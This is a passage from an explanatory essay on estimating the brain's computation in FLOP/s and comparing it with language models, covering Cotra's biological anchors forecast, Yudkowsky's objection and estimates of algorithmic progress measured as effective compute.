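| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks electric currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | about 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Deep network trained by Beniaguev and colleagues | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

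Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, so he takes 10<sup>17</sup> as his upper figure here too. Together with the synaptic count, this gives his central range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. After also considering other methods, he thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10<sup>21</sup>. These figures are for running a system that already has the right software, and training one would take much more computation.

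The last row of the table is the main evidence that his range might be far too low. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex. Each network received the spikes arriving at the neuron's synapses and had to predict its voltage and when it would fire, to the millisecond. The task required a network with seven layers, each 128 channels wide. Carlsmith calculates that this network performs about nine million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

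Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed them from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

This is good evidence that the model neuron is hard to predict, but there are several reasons why a brain-like machine might not need 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s:

- The researchers themselves called the network's size an upper bound and thought a smaller one might work.
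- The brain may not depend on such exact voltages and spike times.
- The network imitated another model, and nobody knows how closely that model resembles a real neuron in a living brain.
- A system that is hard to predict isn't necessarily good at computing. Forecasters use supercomputers to predict hurricanes, but a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

To test directly whether simple models leave out a lot, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a single biological neuron a task that their network could perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that they do. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that one neuron could learn such a task.

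The disagreement is largely about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Simple models add up all the inputs at the cell body. Real dendrites can combine inputs before they reach the cell body, and can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic ones probably have some use.

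Dario Amodei, another adviser, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. A simple model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs uses 1,000 FLOP to add them up and another 10 to pass the sum through a curve that determines the output. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own curve before the cell body combines the ten results, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Since a dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, even the most elaborate version would use about 11 times as many FLOP as the simple model.

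However, this argument assumes that the simple model already processes every input at every time step. If it processes an input only when a spike arrives, 1,000 inputs that each receive one spike a second need an average of one addition per millisecond. Recalculating 100 branches every millisecond would then increase the computation by a factor of hundreds or more. So whether dendrites add a little computation or a lot depends partly on whether the model computes at every spike or at every time step, the same choice that dominates the synaptic estimate.

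### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach starts with a part of the nervous system whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each carrying information about edges or motion in one small patch of the image. He estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion:

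1,000,000 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. He rated each brain by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

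Scaling by size instead of neuron count made a large difference. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he scaled by neuron count and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He later defended using size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain have different structures, and preferred to count neurons.

The starting figure is also uncertain, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be, responds when an expected flash doesn't come, and adapts to a huge range of light levels. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimated that one such network, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, would need about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, and that another, by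 Batty and colleagues, would need 10<sup>14</sup>. Those are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure.

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | From Moravec's 10<sup>9</sup> | From 10<sup>13</sup> | From 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10<sup>3</sup>–10<sup>4</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup>–10<sup>18</sup> |
| Energy use | 4 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
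| Mass or volume | 4 × 10<sup>3</sup>–10<sup>5</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>–10<sup>14</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup>–10<sup>18</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>–10<sup>19</sup> |
| Synapses | 10<sup>5</sup>–10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup>–10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup>–10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup>–10<sup>20</sup> |

The estimate depends more on the model of the retina than on the basis for scaling. The newer networks may be larger than necessary, and the computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network. For the network by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, it falls from about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s when the network predicts the activity of around ten cells to about 10<sup>7</sup> when it predicts that of 2,500. Carlsmith used the lower figure but wasn't confident about it. He treats these results as weak evidence that the brain's computation requirements are above his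 central range.

The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain. It probably changes less with experience, it has fewer connections between cells, and signals in it flow almost entirely in one direction. Someone could instead start from the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture and has the correct label among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person does.

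But nobody knows what share of the visual cortex does that job. Researchers showed images to monkeys and recorded from 307 neurons in the first visual area of the cortex. The image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons. In mice, the animal's own movements also affect this area.

### Limits from energy

Physics sets an upper limit that we can calculate without knowing how neurons work. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, that is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. In 2016 Sandberg gave a limit of 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, but he used 1.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit, which is less than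 half the formula's value.

The brain probably operates far below this limit. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10<sup>5</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If the brain used its whole energy budget at that rate, it would process between about 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second.

These limits are in bits, and nobody has established how many FLOP a computer needs to replace the erasure of one bit in a brain. One FLOP per bit looks generous, since a single FLOP on an ordinary chip involves many operations on bits. But some physical processes that use very little energy take a lot of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than the energy limit suggests, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

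### Communication and traversed edges per second

A limit on how much information neurons receive and send doesn't by itself limit how much they compute. Some experts argue that neurons can't be doing much computation because they receive and send so little information. By a rough estimate, a neuron takes in 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, but factoring shows that a small input can require a huge amount of work. Finding the two prime factors of RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took roughly 900 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

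Communication can still be useful to measure separately, because a computer capable of many FLOP/s may sit idle if it can't store data or move it quickly enough. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic strengths, so his program had to recreate the network's connections at every time step.

AI Impacts proposed comparing brains and computers in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. An edge is a link between two points in a network, and a computer traverses it by following it from one to the other. In a brain, each synapse is an edge, and each spike that crosses it counts as a traversal. AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS. In the few computers it examined, FLOP/s and TEPS rose roughly in proportion. If the same ratio held for brains, a brain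 would perform about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, but AI Impacts hadn't investigated whether it does.

This result overlaps with Carlsmith's range, but it isn't independent of the synaptic method. AI Impacts estimated 1.8 to 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, and multiplying them gives exactly its TEPS range. The only new input is the ratio of FLOPS to TEPS, which amounts to about 500 FLOP per spike instead of the synaptic method's 1 to 100. That ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic and communication in supercomputers, and there is no particular reason to expect the same balance in a brain that evolved.

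If TEPS is not converted to FLOP/s, it avoids the hardest part of the synaptic estimate, which is deciding how much arithmetic to count for each spike. But it leaves out everything a neuron does with its inputs after they arrive. If Beniaguev and colleagues are right about how complicated that processing is, two systems with the same TEPS could differ enormously in how much they compute.

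## Would equal computation mean equal thinking in a human and a machine?

Suppose neuroscientists agreed that a computer needs exactly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s to match a human brain, a figure that is within Carlsmith's range and that some AI chips already reach. We still couldn't treat an hour of the chip's work and an hour of a person's as equal amounts of thinking and add them together as inputs to the next AI system, because the amount of chip time that does the same work as an hour of a person's time can change by a factor of trillions from one task to another.

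### The exchange rate on different tasks

If a human brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a person who speaks three words a second uses about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per word. A language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per token for each active parameter (each internal number it uses for that token), so a model with 10<sup>11</sup> active parameters uses about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token. A token is usually a little less than a word, but if we treat them as equal, the person uses about 1,700 times as much computation per word as the model.

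Now suppose the person takes a minute to multiply two eight-digit numbers, using 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. A chip needs one operation to do the same multiplication. The language model could also do it by writing out its working, which would use 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP if it took 300 tokens.

| Task | Brain (FLOP) | Machine (FLOP) | Brain divided by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing a word, with a language model | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | about 1,700 |
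| Multiplying, with a language model | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1,000 |
| Multiplying, with a chip's own multiplier | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 | 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> |

A better estimate of the brain's speed wouldn't make these rates agree. If the true figure were 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, every number in the last column would be divided by 100, and the rate for the chip's multiplier would still be 36 trillion times the rate for speech.

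The table also counts all of the brain's computation toward a single task. People see, breathe and keep their balance while they talk, and nobody knows what share of the computation belongs to speech. If it is a tenth, the first ratio falls to about 170. By the same method, eight hours of sleep uses about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, as much as speaking 86,000 words.

### Why the same computation achieves different amounts

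The chip needs so little computation to multiply because it has a circuit for that one job. A person using the school method has to work out 64 products of single digits and add them in the right columns without losing track. The brain has no circuit for long multiplication, so it uses general abilities such as memory and attention, which take far more computation to get the same result.

Brains also perform few steps in sequence. Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue between himself and partly imaginary forecasters, that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second. Neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything a brain does on the timescale of perception takes no more than 100 sequential steps. The brain makes up for this with billions of neurons working at once.

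A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing the parallel steps one after another, but the reverse isn't true in general. If a calculation has a billion steps and each needs the result of the one before, a processor that completes a billion steps a second finishes in one second, while a network that completes 100 steps a second needs 116 days, however many neurons it has. Yudkowsky concluded that a skilled enough designer could build general intelligence with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. He treated this as obvious, but the asymmetry is guaranteed to reduce the number of operations only where serial steps help, and nobody has measured how much of human thought would benefit from them.

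He described a similar asymmetry in precision. Synapses are noisy, so adding two 16-bit whole numbers exactly takes more synapses than transistors. Many AI chips perform more operations per second at lower precision, but each operation counts as one FLOP whether it works to three significant figures or fifteen.

A count of FLOP also leaves out the time a machine spends fetching numbers from memory. Suppose our language model stores each parameter in two bytes, so it must read 200 billion bytes to produce a token. If its memory delivers two trillion bytes a second, the reading takes a tenth of a second. A chip capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would finish the arithmetic in 0.0002 seconds and sit idle for the rest of that time. Serving 500 users at once would let the chip use each parameter 500 times per reading, so it could produce almost 500 times as many tokens a second. A brain seems to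 have less of this problem because its synapses both store connection strengths and use them.

Finally, the computation per word leaves out learning. By the age of 32, a brain has performed about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If we spread that over the words a person speaks in 50 years, at 16,000 a day, it adds about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to each word, ten times what the brain uses to say it. A model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and then produced 10<sup>14</sup> tokens would add 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per token, half of what it uses to generate one. Every child also has to learn to talk, but developers can copy a trained model without training it again.

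### How people and models learn

If learning accounts for so much of the computation, perhaps we should compare people and models by how much they use to learn. OpenAI used about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Google used about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to train PaLM in 2022. On our assumption about the brain, training GPT-3 took about a third of an adult's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and training PaLM took two and a half times the adult's total. PaLM wrote fluently on more subjects than any person could, but it couldn't do most of an adult's work.

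Readers discussed this comparison in comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), a post by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. One of them estimated that people outperform language models after taking in the equivalent of a few billion tokens, at least a hundred times less data than the models. If anything, this overstates how much people take in, since someone who took in 3.5 words a second for all 16 waking hours of every day would reach about 2 billion words in 30 years.

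But people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. The same commenter estimated this input at a million bits a second, or 10<sup>15</sup> bits in 30 years. Zheng and Meister's estimate for the senses, a billion bits a second, would give 10<sup>18</sup> bits over the same period. For comparison, another commenter cited an estimate of about 3.2 trillion tokens for the public text available for training, and a third guessed that a token holds at most 20 bits.

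| Measure | Person, first 30 years | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (FLOP) | 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> (GPT-3), 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> (PaLM) |
| Words or tokens | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 3.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> (estimated public text) |
| Bits | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> | at most 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> (the same text) |

A model trained on all that text would receive about 1,500 times as many words as a person, while the person would receive at least 16 times as many bits as the model. These are rough estimates from a forum, but no plausible correction would make the two measures agree.

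We can't settle the matter by declaring one measure correct. Much of what people see is redundant, since a room looks nearly the same from one second to the next, while a page of text may summarise years of somebody's observations. But watching objects fall and collide may be what makes a physics book easy to understand. One commenter cited Helen Keller as evidence that this benefit has limits. She lost her sight and hearing before she was two and became a successful author, although she still had touch and a teacher.

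More data is also harder for a brain to get than for an AI company. A brain can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, while a company can often download more text. Evolution may therefore have favoured brains that use extra computation to learn more from each experience. A commenter inferred that a model much smaller than a brain might match it, given enough data.

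Another commenter disagreed. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can use the same number of FLOP and perform equally well, but he thought the large one would then learn faster from new material. If he is right, two systems with equal computation and equal scores could still differ in what Chollet called intelligence.

Evolution also complicates the comparison, because counting it as the brain's main training run, as one reader suggested, would make the human figures enormous. The reply was that the human genome is far too small to contain what an adult knows. It has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, so it couldn't list the strengths of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. The genome's size limits how much evolution could pass on. But finding a genome that builds a brain so good at learning could still have taken a very long search, just as finding a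 short computer program can.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, Cotra had already incorporated this ambiguity into a forecast of when an AI project would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

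Cotra used six views of what it took to "train" the human brain, called them biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* summarises the medians.

| Anchor | Median computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime, from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
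| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the chance that every anchor was much too low.

The lifetime median is 10,000 times our plain product of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra considered even 10<sup>27</sup> far too low, partly because the things engineers build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestors were alive at any time, each doing as much computation on average as a nematode worm. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the overall result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

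The neural network anchors, to which Cotra gave most of the weight, are based on the brain's computing speed rather than its history. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would perform about as many FLOP as a brain per "subjective second", the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a model that reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second and runs at 1,000 times the brain's FLOP/s would use as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain does.

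She then estimated how many examples the model would need and the effective horizon length, her term for how much experience each example would involve. Testing whether a change to the parameters helped takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a company.

If a model uses 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per subjective second and needs 10<sup>13</sup> examples, training takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with a horizon of one second and about 10<sup>33</sup> with a horizon of one day. Cotra considered horizons from one second to 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (about 32 years) and named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, which an exact figure for the brain's FLOP/s would not have reduced.

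She converted computation into dates by projecting computing prices, developers' spending and algorithmic progress. The genome anchor used the same brain-speed assumption but limited the model to as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued that no choice of anchors could make the method work, because brains and AI systems use computation in different ways. Nobody would infer from the brain's 20 watts that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought that matching FLOP seems more reasonable only because people know less about how brains use computation.

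In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters had a graph only for the first. He also expected the estimates to be too high, since researchers keep discovering methods that need less computation and rarely forget them. Moravec had scaled up from the retina to estimate that human-level AI would need 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, and predicted it for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. The V100 chip is ten times faster than that, but someone who owns one still needs to know how to build a mind.

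Watts and FLOP differ, however, because developers have repeatedly built better models by using more training computation, whereas an AI system doesn't become more capable when its chips waste more electricity. That makes computation a relevant quantity to forecast, but it doesn't show that an AI system will need the same amount as a brain uses.

Cotra's defenders also weakened the claim. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that the anchors bound the date of transformative AI but don't pinpoint it. If a brute-force method would work, developers will probably have transformative AI by the time they can afford that method, whether they use it or a cheaper one. This argument requires the brute-force method to work, but it doesn't require humans and machines to use computation in the same way.

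That condition is hardest to meet for evolution, the anchor that looks most like a safe upper limit. Animals evolved in a world of weather, food and predators, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that simulating such a world would take far more computation than storing text or running an old video game. A budget that covers only the animals' nervous systems could therefore be too small to repeat what evolution did.

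The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asking for evidence against his view of Open Philanthropy's record. A commenter whose AI safety work the organisation had funded said that biological anchors were a bad way to predict timelines, but that every other way was worse. His main reason was that comparisons between natural and artificial devices had roughly worked in a few cases where the answer was known.

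He worried most about the method's assumption that the performance gap between nature's designs and human ones is about the same in different fields at any given time. He said the written support for this was an eight-page document. The assumption is plausible, but hardly anyone has tested it. He wanted a fixed rule for choosing what to compare, more examples, and a check on whether the gap was also similar across fields in 1950 or 2000. He also asked why Cotra matched the size of a brain to the size of a network instead of matching the computation each used in training.

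### The forecast and events to 2026

Cotra soon shortened her forecast. By 2022 she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that she now thought AI able to speed up AI research would be enough, because it could help build the rest. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice.

In February 2026, Alexander returned to the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, had grown 10.7-fold a year, while the forecasters had expected about 3.6-fold. Over five years, the expected rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate gives a 140,000-fold increase. Most of the error came from the part of the model that covered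 algorithms, on which Cotra said she had spent the least time.

Crox put the corrected growth rates into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, which adds feedback from AI to AI research, and got 2030 as the date for AGI. Alexander wrote that this matches current opinion, but matching opinion is weak evidence. The corrections were to how fast computation grew, so they didn't test how much computation transformative AI needs, which is the only part of the forecast that depends on brains.

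So far, we can test only the bottom of that range. If we start from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 and apply Epoch AI's growth rate for six years, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> effective FLOP. That is more than the lifetime anchor but 200 times less than the short-horizon one. The world economy isn't doubling every two and a half years, so a lifetime's worth of computation doesn't seem to have been enough, although an economy might take years to respond to a new technology. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

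Alexander argued that progress had also ruled out the anchor based on horizons of seconds, because AI systems could already complete tasks that take people hours. But the length of a task a model can complete isn't the same as the amount of experience in each of its training examples. A model that learned mostly by predicting the next word may still complete a programming task that takes a person an hour. If so, that would suggest short-horizon training is more effective than Cotra first expected, which would favour the lower estimates.

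Yudkowsky had also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant. Alexander judged that none had appeared by early 2026 and that adding computation was still producing fairly predictable gains. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 looked too late. So far, events support forecasting AI progress from computation much more than they support using the human brain to set the target.

### Comparisons that still work

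An exchange rate that is wrong by a factor of a thousand can still show that a project is hopeless. The fastest computers of the 1960s performed a few million FLOP/s. A computer performing one million would take more than 30 billion years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a human lifetime. Good's contemporaries could have hoped for much better algorithms, but even a rough estimate of the brain's computation shows that they would have needed an improvement of many millions. A company can't use the same estimate to decide whether it needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or 10<sup>30</sup>.

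For a single task, we can compare energy use without knowing the brain's FLOP/s. A 20-watt brain that produces three words a second uses about 7 joules per word. If a chip performs 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule, our language model uses 0.2 joules per word. The brain therefore uses about 33 times as much energy as the model, compared with 1,700 times as many FLOP, and the electricity bill depends on the energy. Like the exchange rate between the clerks and the claims program, this energy ratio applies only to one task.

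FLOP work best for comparing machines of the same kind. If two models have the same design and learn from the same sort of data, the one trained with more computation will probably perform better. Even then, performance depends on how developers divide the computation between the size of the model and the amount of data. Cotra's report used a 2020 finding that the data should grow as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large would need about 40 times the data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the data should grow in direct proportion, so the same model would need 100 times as much. Developers who followed the newer rule could get a better model from the same number of FLOP. A self-improving system would probably change its training methods with every version, so FLOP alone wouldn't be enough to compare it even with its predecessor.

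## Can better algorithms be counted as extra computation?

By Yudkowsky's figures, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 Elo points higher than Deep Blue while running on a machine about a fifth as fast as Deep Blue's. A measure based only on hardware speed would therefore show computer chess getting worse.

One way to measure a software improvement is to calculate how much extra hardware would have had the same effect. At the average gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computation, Deep Blue would have needed about 120 times its hardware to gain 500 points. Deep Rybka 3 was that much stronger with a fifth of Deep Blue's hardware, so its software improvement was equivalent to nearly 600 times as much hardware. At the Deep Blue team's estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase, the factor rises to about 1,600, because more hardware is needed to match the same improvement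 when each increase helps less.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaner test, which used SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better software had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

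An AI system that improves its own training methods could likewise become more capable on the chips it already has, and counting FLOP would not capture the improvement. Researchers therefore try to count better algorithms as extra computation.

### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If an old method needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, the new method is four times as efficient. Effective compute is physical training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a baseline method. A training run that uses 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with the new method therefore has 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> effective FLOP, the amount the old method would need to produce an equally good model. Economists make a similar adjustment when they convert wages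 from different years into 1990 dollars.

This definition avoids a problem with most scales of intelligence because it depends only on which models perform equally well. Two models with the same score still tie if we replace every score with its logarithm. Effective compute is also a ratio scale, but its ratios compare amounts of computation, and a model with twice the effective compute isn't twice as able.

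Hernandez and Brown (2020) made early use of this idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They also estimated that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018, multiplying a 25-fold gain in efficiency by a 300,000-fold increase in the computation used by the largest AI experiments. They cautioned that progress on image classifiers might not represent AI as a whole.

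The result also depends on the target level of capability. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, point out that early methods can reach an easy target with modest extra computation, so later methods seem to save little. For a hard target, the early methods might need an enormous amount. The choice of target can change the estimated pace of progress by about a factor of ten. If the old method levels off below the target, no amount of computation is enough and the ratio is undefined.

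### What growth in computation leaves unexplained

Retraining every old model at many sizes would be far too expensive, so researchers usually estimate efficiency from published results. They work out how much of the improvement the growth in computation explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the Solow residual, which economists use to estimate technological progress as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain.

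*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) converts better algorithms into extra computation using a single capability score estimated from many tests. Among models trained by the same method, a tenfold increase in computation raised the score by about 0.39. The best models' scores rose by about 0.30 a year more than their computation explained. That is 77% of the gain from a tenfold increase, and 10<sup>0.77</sup> is about 6, so the computation needed for a given score was falling about sixfold a year.

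The figure of 0.39 is an average over three families of LLaMA, Meta's openly available language models. The figure is different for each family.

| Family | Gain in score per tenfold increase in computation | Estimated growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 20× |

As in chess, we attribute more of the improvement to algorithms when extra computation helps less. Ho, Denain and their co-authors were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. When statistical error is also included, their estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year.

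Besides better algorithms, the unexplained part includes anything else that raised scores, such as better data or training aimed at the tests, and any errors in the estimates of computation. Anson Ho argues in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the unexplained part comes from better data, so he prefers the term "software progress".

One of his examples is DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took only 3% as much computation to train, not counting the computation used to train BERT itself. This kind of saving is available only to a model with a capable predecessor, and every version of a self-improving system after the first has one.

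### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The usual historical baseline comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which errors fall as models and datasets grow, and the effective size of both grows exponentially with the calendar date. The best fit implied that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold a year.

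Later estimates cover more of the development process, including post-training, in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues of a 3.5-fold gain per year for the whole process.

The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models that used training computation most efficiently at each date. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.)

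| Source | What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.8–5.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Whole development stack | 3.5× | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models with the highest scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models with the most efficient training | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
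| MIRI (2025) | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | – | 16–60× |

Over three years, threefold yearly growth multiplies efficiency by 27, and sixtyfold yearly growth multiplies it by 216,000. Some of this difference arises because the estimates measure different things. A developer who is catching up can copy methods the leader had to discover, so catch-up progress may well be faster than progress at the frontier.

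A commenter on the MIRI post nevertheless thought it overestimated catch-up progress. Developers may have trained newer models more heavily for the tests, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering. That is a real improvement, but it can replace computation during training with computation each time the model is used, and effective compute doesn't include the latter.

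The lower estimates have problems too. The 2024 analysis assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine, and Ho, who led the original study, called the objection potentially devastating. Ho's own figure of 10 times a year is, he acknowledges, a rough guess.

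Comparing just two models requires fewer assumptions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Epoch AI calculates that this implies algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Efficiency has probably grown several-fold a year, but nobody has measured the rate precisely enough to distinguish threefold from tenfold annual growth.

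### Gains that grow with scale

GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3 model came out almost six years apart. If training had become 10 times as efficient each year, the gain over that period would be about a millionfold, although Ho notes that the two models' designs aren't that different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such gains experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The baseline estimate of almost threefold a year implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. To see where it came from, they reversed individual improvements to the design and training of a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computation.

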